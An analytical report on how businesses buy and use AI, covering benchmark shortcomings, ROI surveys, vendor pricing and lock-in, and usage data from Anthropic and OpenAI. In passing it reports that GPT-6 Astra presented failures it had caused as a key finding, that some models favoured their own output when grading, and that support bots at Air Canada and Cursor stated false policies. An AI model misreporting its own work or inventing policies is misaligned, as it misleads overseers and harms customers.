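Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular company's work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a buyer relying on the index would have expected similar results.

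The percentages measure how many items on a grading checklist a model's work satisfied, so a score of 65% still means a failed task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch's researchers recognised the mistake because they run such experiments themselves. A company that buys AI to do work its own staff don't understand could easily miss it. The company can't safely leave the checking to AI either, because in the November test the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

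GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead in October at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, a buyer who saw no difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in October would have seen a large one a month later.

Epoch's work differs from typical office work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks for October, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks lean towards what AI still does badly. A retailer with simpler work might be satisfied with any of the six models.

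Other tests rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the overall ranking might have been a poor guide for a company choosing a model to write its code.

Businesses can get poor value from a better model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Fable costs $40 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. A company that used Fable for everything could therefore pay about double for most of its work with little improvement.

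Buyers can run their own trials, but these are getting harder to design. The business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors and invented facts (Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). A trial that looks only for invented facts would miss these weaknesses. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, an interview recorded at a Microsoft conference, Nadella argued that every business needs private tests because developers can tune their models to do well on public ones.

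Paying by result would spare buyers some of this trouble, since a vendor would earn less if its model failed. Nadella said customers love the idea until they have a result to pay for, but then "it's like giving away royalty" and they ask to go back to paying per user or for usage. He sells both kinds of plan, but his explanation is plausible. Under those plans, a buyer keeps all the savings if the tool works but still has to pay if it fails.

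### What businesses get for their money

The most basic way to waste money on AI is to buy it and not use it. Moskovitz described idle chatbot seats like this to Stratechery. If a company pays $20 a month for each of 1,000 employees and 400 of them never open the product, it pays about $33 a month for each person who does. Moskovitz gave no figure for how common this is. He said AI had become hard to sell to chief information officers, partly because they had had bad experiences with other vendors. So buyers do learn from bad purchases, but they may also come to distrust good products.

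*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of returns because it covers a broad sample of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reached with the help of central banks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of firms were using AI, but 89% of executives reported that it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. At most, about one in six firms using AI had noticed a difference.

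The survey ended before the surge in business spending on agents in 2026, so it may understate what AI now does for companies. But in August, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported similar results from McKinsey's annual survey. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, while 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

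That gap may exist because people overestimate how much time they save, or spend the saved time on work that brings in no money. The benefit may also come later. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, think companies have become more productive but have yet to see the extra revenue. They also found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions.

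The most favourable figures come from Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), in which 80% of managers and executives at American enterprises reported a positive return on AI and 28% a strongly positive one. Managers can believe that a tool pays for itself even if the accounts don't show it, so this is weaker evidence than reported profits. Amodei says he tries to steer customers towards doing more instead of cutting costs, and the survey gives that approach some support. Among departments that judged AI by growth, 35% reported strong returns, compared with 13% of those that looked only at efficiency. But the departments that measured growth may simply have been better run.

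Vendors have collected their money in the meantime. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on profit stayed flat. The companies that do benefit may be benefiting much more than before, which that share would not reveal. But Hale (2026), in *The progress is real*, relays a Deloitte finding that even firms starting to see a return lack insight into what actually works. A buyer who can't tell which spending paid off can't reward the vendor responsible for it. (Deloitte and McKinsey both sell advice to companies in this position.)

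### The cost of leaving

Customers are locked in when switching is so expensive or difficult that they stay with a vendor they would otherwise leave. A vendor can also keep rivals out by bundling a new product with one that customers already need. In 2020, the messaging company Slack complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was doing this by bundling Teams with its office software. In 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that this had given Teams an unfair advantage. In September 2025 it accepted Microsoft's promises to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price, make rival products work better with its software and let customers take their Teams data elsewhere. The promises are binding for at least seven years. The Commission imposed no fine and did not formally find that Microsoft had broken the law.

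The buyers in that case were businesses, many with lawyers and purchasing departments, yet they got those terms only after a regulator intervened. Individuals have fared no better with Microsoft's AI. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued the company over how it added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, when they could have kept their old plan at the old price. The annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

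The Australian case concerns consumer plans, so it is not evidence that Microsoft misled businesses. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would also raise prices for its business suites from July 2026, citing the AI and security features it had added. Microsoft 365 E3, a common version for large companies, was to rise from $36 to $39 per user per month.

AI developers have raised prices for businesses more sharply. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic's Enterprise seats used to include enough usage for a typical working day. Anthropic replaced them with $20 seats plus usage at full price. Willison notes that business customers tend to sign for a year at a time, and existing customers discovered the change when they renewed. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. Both companies also released more expensive models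 that month. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 once Willison allowed for its new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same document into more tokens, the bill goes up even when the price per token doesn't, so a buyer who compares price lists can miss the increase.

Individuals got a far better deal than businesses. Willison was paying $200 a month for two personal subscriptions, one from each company, and estimated that his usage over 30 days would have cost $2,180 at business prices. He uses the products more than most subscribers, who get much less for their money, but a business would have paid nearly 11 times as much for the same usage. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that enterprise vendors treat businesses especially well.

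Prices do not only go up. Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 did, and Mowshowitz reports that it is faster as well.

Some software companies also make it harder to leave by controlling access to the customer's data. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Box CEO Says AI Will Entrench Old-Guard Enterprise Apps, Not Hurt Them* that Salesforce, Figma and others have limited what AI start-ups can reach, even when the customer gives permission. Salesforce has done this even though Slack, which it has owned since 2021, complained about Microsoft's bundling. Levie told The Information that Box won't limit access because the data belongs to its customers. That position is principled, and it is also a good way to sell Box to companies that are annoyed with Salesforce.

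### Paying for waste

A vendor that charges by usage has little reason to discourage waste until the customer notices it. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI even gave awards to customers who had used more than 10 billion tokens, with higher awards at 100 billion and 1 trillion.

Uber is the best-known example of a business whose AI spending grew out of control. Its chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, then said on a podcast that a quarter of Uber's code changes might come through Claude Code, but that it was very hard to connect this with 25% more useful features for customers. Without that connection, he said, the spending was harder to justify.

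Willison thinks the press made too much of this. Uber set its budget in 2025, and Claude Code became really good only in November of that year, so the overspending may show mainly that engineers found it useful. He may be right about the engineers, but Macdonald's problem remains because the company needs to know whether a task was worth doing, even when an engineer can see that an agent finished it.

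Headlines about Uber used "tokenmaxxing" to mean consuming as many tokens as possible. An employer encourages this if it treats token use as a sign of productivity. Someone who leaves ten agents running all night on a pointless project will then look more productive than a colleague who solves a problem with one good question, and the vendor will earn more from the pointless project. Nadella told Latent Space that the backlash against tokenmaxxing arose because the industry had not learned to create value with tokens at every step.

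Buyers can limit their spending. Moskovitz said Asana was building a system that would let a chief executive buy $1 million of computing and give each department head $100,000 to distribute. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had already constrained their use of AI. A budget caps total spending but doesn't show which tokens were wasted, so a department can still use up its $100,000 on bad ideas. Moskovitz thought financial firms were willing to pay large bills for the best models because they could see the return. Usage pricing suits buyers like these, who can check whether more computation made more money.

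### How buyers protect themselves

Supporters of enterprise vendors can answer that businesses negotiate, run audits and buy from several suppliers, which few individuals do. As a check on whether this works, Nadella suggested that a company replace one developer's model with another's and see whether it can get equal or better results on its private tests. "If you can, then you're in control," he said. Microsoft sells a platform for switching between models, so it gains when companies take this advice.

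Microsoft has also been a buyer of AI tools. In 2026 it began cancelling its engineers' licences for Claude Code, officially so that they would use its own Copilot tool. Sources told a reporter at The Verge, whom Willison quotes, that saving money was another reason. Unlike Microsoft, most buyers don't have a competing product of their own to switch to.

Surveys from 2025 suggest that companies spread their purchases across suppliers but seldom drop one. Andreessen Horowitz found that 37% of the technology chiefs it surveyed were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% of the companies it asked had switched providers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had halved since 2023. That could have happened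 with little switching if companies left their existing systems alone and gave new projects to a different vendor. In that case, vendors have to compete hard for new work, but less hard to keep customers whose systems already depend on them.

A business can also threaten to build its own software. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. But Levie told Platformer that he had approved no projects at Box to replace software it already buys, because each homemade system would need maintenance and security fixes for years. He also argued that some vendors will gain leverage as customers' agents come to rely on the data those vendors hold. A retailer that builds its own support software with Claude or Codex depends less on its software vendor but more on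 Anthropic or OpenAI.

Large companies can bargain with AI vendors and compare their models more easily than small ones can. A customer that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic can ask for a discount and pay staff to test rival models. A shop with five employees accepts the listed price, much as an individual subscriber does.

### The buyer's own customers

Shoppers who contact the retailer's support team have none of these protections. They depend on the retailer wanting to serve them well, and the savings from automation can outweigh the losses from a lot of bad service. In the earlier example, the retailer pays $29,700 a month for an AI agent that resolves 30,000 queries, and comes out about $200,000 ahead after dismissing 50 workers. If 2% of the agent's answers were badly wrong, it would make 600 mistakes a month. Even if the workers would have made none, the retailer would do better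 to keep them only if each mistake cost it more than about $330 on average, and a mistake that loses a shopper $100 costs the retailer nothing if the shopper keeps buying there.

Many customers expect AI to make customer service worse. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and their most common worry was that reaching a person would become harder. AI has improved a great deal since then, but customers were still complaining in 2025. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer satisfaction, reported that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The other four in five or so got some benefit. Neither survey compared AI with the human service customers would otherwise have received,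 which at many companies involves a long wait on hold.

Businesses that buy support bots have occasionally had to pay for the bots' errors. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about C$812. The ruling gives companies a reason to care about accuracy, but few people will go to a tribunal over such a small sum.

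Customers who can leave easily have more influence. In April 2025, an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor falsely told users who kept getting logged out that a new policy limited them to one device. Some users announced publicly that they were cancelling, and a co-founder apologised. Cursor's customers were programmers who had several similar tools to choose from and an online forum where they could compare experiences.

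A careful buyer can prevent many of these errors. Moskovitz told Stratechery that companies should start AI on low-stakes questions, monitor satisfaction scores and mistakes continuously, and let it do more only as they gain confidence. Instead, he saw companies dismiss a support worker, put in a bot and then find that it worked only 60% of the time. The vendor may have delivered what the contract promised, and shoppers whose problems the bot couldn't solve would have discovered its failures before the buyer did.

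## What each kind of revenue has led companies to build

If selling to employers pushes AI vendors towards replacing workers, and selling advertising pushes them towards holding people's attention, then their products, and how people use them, should differ. It is also useful to compare these products with what workers want, because a vendor that served workers well would presumably build some of it.

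### What workers want to hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to do a task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well the agents of early 2025 could do each task. The two ratings sort the tasks into four zones:

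| | AI can do the task | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | Automation "Green Light" Zone | R&D Opportunity Zone |
| Workers don't want it automated | Automation "Red Light" Zone | Low Priority Zone |

Workers favoured automation, with an average rating above 3, for 46.1% of tasks. Much of that support was mild, with only about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more. The most common reason, given in 69% of responses open to automation, was to free up time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied a lot between fields. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17% of tasks, and several said they would accept help with tedious organising but not with creative work.

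The workers also said how much human involvement each task needed. In 47 of the 104 occupations, they most often chose an equal partnership between person and AI. For almost half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. An employer that pays for both wages and AI has a financial reason to prefer the lower level the experts chose.

To see what companies were building, Shao and colleagues looked at start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor that funds and trains new companies. They had a language model read each company's description and match it to the tasks its product might do. Of these matches, 41.0% were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, where workers did not want automation. (This is a share of matches, not of companies, because one company can match several tasks.)

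If a rating of 3 separates high from low desire, about 54% of all tasks are in those two zones, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have landed there more often than these did. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task. The founders seem to have neither sought out unwanted automation nor avoided it, which might happen if they were thinking mainly about what buyers would pay for.

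The mapping does not separate start-ups that sell to employers from those that sell to individuals, so it can't show which kind gives more attention to workers. Some evidence suggests that employers aren't the only reason for the mismatch. Many people using Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, had chosen it themselves, yet the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of its use around the start of 2025.

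Workers may also want to hand over a task without agreeing to what their employer does next. Suppose that all 100 support workers at a retailer want AI to look up orders for them, a task that takes 40% of their time. A vendor could build the tool they asked for, and the retailer could then dismiss 40 of them. The surveyed workers thought about job security before they answered, but they could not know what their employers would decide. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some may also have hidden their real opinions for fear of surveillance or losing their jobs.

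The capability ratings are also out of date. As AI improves, tasks move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Some move from Opportunity to Green Light, which workers should welcome, but others move from Low Priority to Red Light. A start-up that seemed harmless in 2025 because its product didn't work may now be automating a task that workers wanted to keep.

### How businesses and individuals use Claude

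Since early 2025, Anthropic has published data on how people use Claude in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. Claude sorts samples of conversations into automation and augmentation, based on how the user worked with it. Automation includes directive use, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which Claude does the task and the user makes corrections as needed. Augmentation includes asking Claude to explain something, working on a task with it over several rounds, and asking for comments on one's own work.

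The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) compared a million chats on individual accounts with a million records from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. About three quarters of the API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of the chats.

| Date of the sample | Chats: augmentation | Chats: automation | API: automation |
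|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Slightly lower or unchanged | Sharply lower |

The 77% comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025, and the 53% from the marketing news site PPC Land. Chat users moved towards automation during 2025 and then partly back. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer.

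The fall in API automation in February 2026 is harder to interpret. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation "decreased sharply" in the API data while augmentation rose only slightly, so many more records must have fitted neither category. The traffic had also changed, because a large share of it now came from Claude Code, which splits one programming job into many small requests. The fall therefore does not show that businesses had become keener on collaboration. Two fairly hands-off uses had at least doubled their share since November: monitoring markets and proposing trades, and sales outreach, such as finding potential customers and writing to them.

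### Why API use looks more automated

API customers automate more partly because APIs are meant for automation. A person who wants to discuss a draft with Claude opens a chat window, while a company that wants to sort 10,000 emails overnight writes a program that runs with nobody there to ask follow-up questions.

The counting method widens the gap, because Anthropic can see a whole chat but only one request and one reply at a time from the API. If a support worker asks Claude in a chat for a draft reply, then a shorter version, then a friendlier one, that counts as augmentation because she and Claude are working on the task together. If she does the same thing through her employer's software, it can appear as three separate records in which Claude received an instruction and carried it out.

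A tool that helps workers can therefore look like one that replaces them. If the reply-suggesting assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had sent each request to Claude, the record would have shown a customer's message and a finished answer, with no sign that a person was about to rewrite it. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a manager working with Claude on a plan to close a department would count as augmentation.

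It is also safer to read the figures as a comparison between software and people using Claude than between businesses and individuals. The chats came from Free, Pro and Max accounts, so employees chatting with Claude through a company's Enterprise plan were in neither sample. The API sample left out businesses that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) has more evidence about jobs, from 66 interviews its economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. The sample included only Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't show how many people these companies would have hired without AI. Still, the finding about hiring is more believable because it isn't flattering to a company that sells to employers.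 People who aren't hired also have no say in which AI tools a company buys.

### How people use ChatGPT

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages differently, by whether they relate to work. Its 2025 study, written with researchers at Duke and Harvard, analysed more than 1.5 million chats. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 73% of conversations in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of that increase came from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than from new users with different habits.

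The share of ChatGPT messages that were about work fell steadily until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI published those figures less than two weeks after it began testing advertisements. Axios suggested that the shift could help the new advertising business, since people were bringing more of their personal lives to ChatGPT. But the shift began long before ChatGPT had advertisements.

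Work makes up a larger share of the use of Claude's chat product than of ChatGPT. It accounted for 46% of Claude conversations in both November 2025 and February 2026, although personal use rose from 35% to 42% as coursework declined. ChatGPT's figure was 27%, but the gap is approximate because the two companies define work differently and took their samples in different months. Advertising can't explain the gap, because neither product carried ads when the samples were taken. Both companies offered individuals a free version and monthly subscriptions, so the gap probably has more to do with the people each product attracted and what each model was good at.

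In the report that launched its Signals data series, OpenAI (2026) also sorted messages by what people wanted from them, into "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (having ChatGPT perform a task) and "expressing" (neither). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This resembles the difference between Claude's API and its chats, but the data covered only individual accounts. Some of the difference that seems to come from having business customers may therefore come from people using AI for work.

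"Doing" is not the same as automation, though. Asking ChatGPT for a contract and then requesting changes over six drafts is "doing", but Anthropic would probably call it augmentation.

The newest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and still leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Judging OpenAI by its consumer chats alone would therefore miss a large part of its business. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that enterprise made up more than 40% of its revenue and was on track to equal consumer revenue by the end of the year, though it did not explain how it separated the two.

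OpenAI sells Codex to both organisations and individuals, so we can compare how the two groups use it. According to OpenAI, Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. Antoine Buteau's summary of an OpenAI research paper gives a similar figure of 63.3% for organisational users, but 16.5% for individuals. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers sampled between 0.1% and 4% of active users from January to June.

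So organisations rely on agents far more than individuals do, but token counts overstate how much both groups use them. If a job in Codex uses 20 times as many tokens as a chat, a 63.3% share of tokens corresponds to about 8% of all jobs and chats, and a 16.5% share to about 1%. The Next Web notes that every figure in the paper comes from OpenAI, which profits if more people use Codex.

### What companies have launched

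Some of the best-known launches since 2024 fit the expected pattern:

| Product | Company and year | What it does | Who paid at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | Salesforce, 2024 | Answers customers and does office tasks | Businesses |
| Claude Code | Anthropic, 2025 | Writes and runs software | Developers and businesses, by usage |
| Codex agent | OpenAI, 2025 | Writes and runs software | Subscribers and businesses |
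| Ani | xAI, 2025 | Acts as an animated companion | Subscribers |
| Vibes | Meta, 2025 | Shows a feed of AI-made videos | Free to users |
| Sora app | OpenAI, 2025 | Lets people make and share AI videos | Free to users |
| Instant Checkout | OpenAI, 2025 | Lets people buy products inside ChatGPT | Shops, through a fee on sales |
| Cowork | Anthropic, 2026 | Does office tasks with a user's files | Subscribers on the most expensive individual plan |

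Salesforce, which sells to businesses, launched a product for support and office work. Meta, which gets most of its revenue from advertising, launched a video feed. Anthropic has launched neither a video feed nor a companion app. OpenAI serves businesses and consumers and has built products for both. It launched Instant Checkout and the Sora app on consecutive days in September 2025 and made Codex generally available the following week.

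In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) expect products like Sora to become more important. They argue that entertainment will be a primary business model for the largest AI companies because these companies must earn back enormous investments. They doubt that selling tools for work will bring in enough, since OpenAI's deals for computing power alone could cost around $1 trillion.

They also think entertainment is easier to get right. An AI model that invents a court case in a legal brief gets the lawyer in trouble, but readers may enjoy what it invents in a story. Many people already use AI for fun. Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, had an estimated 20 to 28 million monthly users in August 2025, about 53% of them under 25. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that year, 73% had used an AI companion, and the most common reason they gave was that it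 was entertaining.

These figures show that there is an audience, but not yet a business. Since Kommers and Holtzman wrote their paper in January 2026, sales to companies have grown much faster than they seemed to expect. Anthropic has grown without a video feed, and advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. In their favour, OpenAI reported in August that multimedia was the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages, though that includes work such as editing product photos as well as entertainment such as joke videos.

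Kommers and Holtzman don't assume that entertainment is bad for people. Stories, jokes and games help people make sense of their lives and get on with one another, and they complain that AI developers test cultural products for harm but hardly ever for benefit. So the launches can't show which companies treat their customers better. A good story may do more for someone than a tool that writes her expense reports. But a companion app that makes it hard to say goodbye is plainly not serving users who want to leave.

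### Products that don't fit the pattern

Anthropic first released Cowork, its office agent, as a preview for individual subscribers on the Max plan, which costs at least $100 a month, and brought it to business plans later. It also added Claude Code to individual subscriptions in the spring of 2025, a few months before including it with business seats, although companies could already pay for it by usage. Many programmers bought these subscriptions for themselves. Claude Code can do a large part of a programmer's job, so at least some workers wanted this kind of automation without an employer's encouragement.

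Some people use Claude Code for work other than programming, and Anthropic classified 13% of sessions as producing analysis or prose. A freelance accountant who pays for such a tool keeps whatever time it saves her, but if an employer buys it for its staff, the employer decides who gets the benefit.

For the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how each person used Claude. In the survey, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Users who handed over whole tasks most often were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

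That is encouraging for people who choose to automate their own work, but they are an unusual group. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The survey could not include people whose employers had replaced them with software that calls Claude, unless they also used Claude themselves. Even in this group, more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

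Money from businesses can also pay for products that compete for attention. A company that has Claude write thousands of cold sales emails is paying to interrupt people. In November 2025, personalised sales emails to other businesses made up about 0.5% of Anthropic's API traffic. A companion app that rents its model by the token is a business customer too, so the model's developer earns more when lonely people talk for longer, even if it has never sold an advertisement. Interest in shopping isn't limited to consumer companies either. In its essay against advertising, Anthropic expressed interest in having Claude make purchases and bookings for users.

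### Why the pattern does not show a cause

Even if every company's products matched its kind of revenue, the revenue might not be the reason. Companies choose their business models, and the reasons for that choice may also shape what they build. If Amodei and his co-founders chose business customers because they disliked products designed to capture attention, Anthropic would probably have avoided video feeds whatever its source of revenue.

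The strengths of a company's models could also explain both its revenue and its products. Claude was good at writing code, so programmers paid for it, and Anthropic had more reason to build tools for them. ChatGPT became popular with the public almost immediately, before OpenAI had a plan for advertising on it. Early success can then reinforce itself through the path dependence Acemoglu and colleagues describe. After a few years, it is hard to tell how much of a company's behaviour comes from its current revenue and how much from an early success.

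The design of a product also matters, whoever pays for it. In the June edition, Anthropic rated how much freedom users gave Claude to make decisions, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kinds of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single human request in Claude Code. In conversations with Sonnet models alone, the gap was 0.26 points.

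The same subscription can pay for both products, so differences in who pays can't easily explain the whole gap in how much people automate. Some of the gap may exist because people who like to delegate choose Claude Code. But a vendor can evidently change how much people automate by changing the product, without changing its customers or prices.

Revenue also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's own staff use Codex so heavily. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text they got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. They weren't customers OpenAI had to persuade to spend more. They had easy access, knew the models well and could complain directly to the people who built them, though they also worked for the company that sells Codex.

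### Better tests

A more convincing test would compare one vendor's product before and after a pricing change, such as HubSpot's move in April 2026 to charging only for resolved conversations. If pricing affects what vendors build, HubSpot should have put more effort since then into agents that can resolve queries without human help.

Comparing HubSpot before and after the change would not be enough, because AI was improving everywhere. A researcher would also need a similar vendor that kept its old prices. The estimated effect would be

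(HubSpot after − HubSpot before) − (other vendor after − other vendor before).

Suppose that agents working alone accounted for 40% of HubSpot's new support features before the change and 60% afterwards, while the other vendor's share rose from 40% to 55%. Then 15 of HubSpot's 20 percentage points of growth would probably have happened anyway, leaving 5 to attribute to the new price. Even this estimate could mislead if HubSpot changed its price because its agent had just become much better, since the improvement would then have caused the new price.

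Anthropic's switch to usage fees for Enterprise customers avoids part of that problem. Because the new terms reached existing customers at renewal, similar companies switched in different months depending on when they had first signed. With Anthropic's records, a researcher could check whether companies automated more or less once they began paying for each use. That would show how buyers respond to a price, but not how the price affects what Anthropic builds.

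Advertising in ChatGPT offers a similar opportunity, because OpenAI introduced it country by country and only on the cheaper plans. If free users began to have longer conversations in countries with advertisements but not in countries that didn't have them yet, advertising would be a likely cause. Researchers could use this comparison to detect changes to the app, such as more reminders to come back, but not changes to the model itself if both groups of countries used the same one. For that, they would have to give successive models the same test conversations and check whether newer models were more flattering or more likely to prolong conversations. Even then, the models would also differ in many ways unrelated to advertising.

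Salesforce's purchase of Fin may provide the best test of whether seat revenue restrains automation. Salesforce now loses a seat fee when Fin's agent replaces a support worker who uses Salesforce's own helpdesk, but HubSpot loses the fee if the worker uses HubSpot's. If seat revenue matters, Fin should become more expensive or improve more slowly on Salesforce's helpdesk than on HubSpot's. The deal closed too recently to tell whether either has happened.
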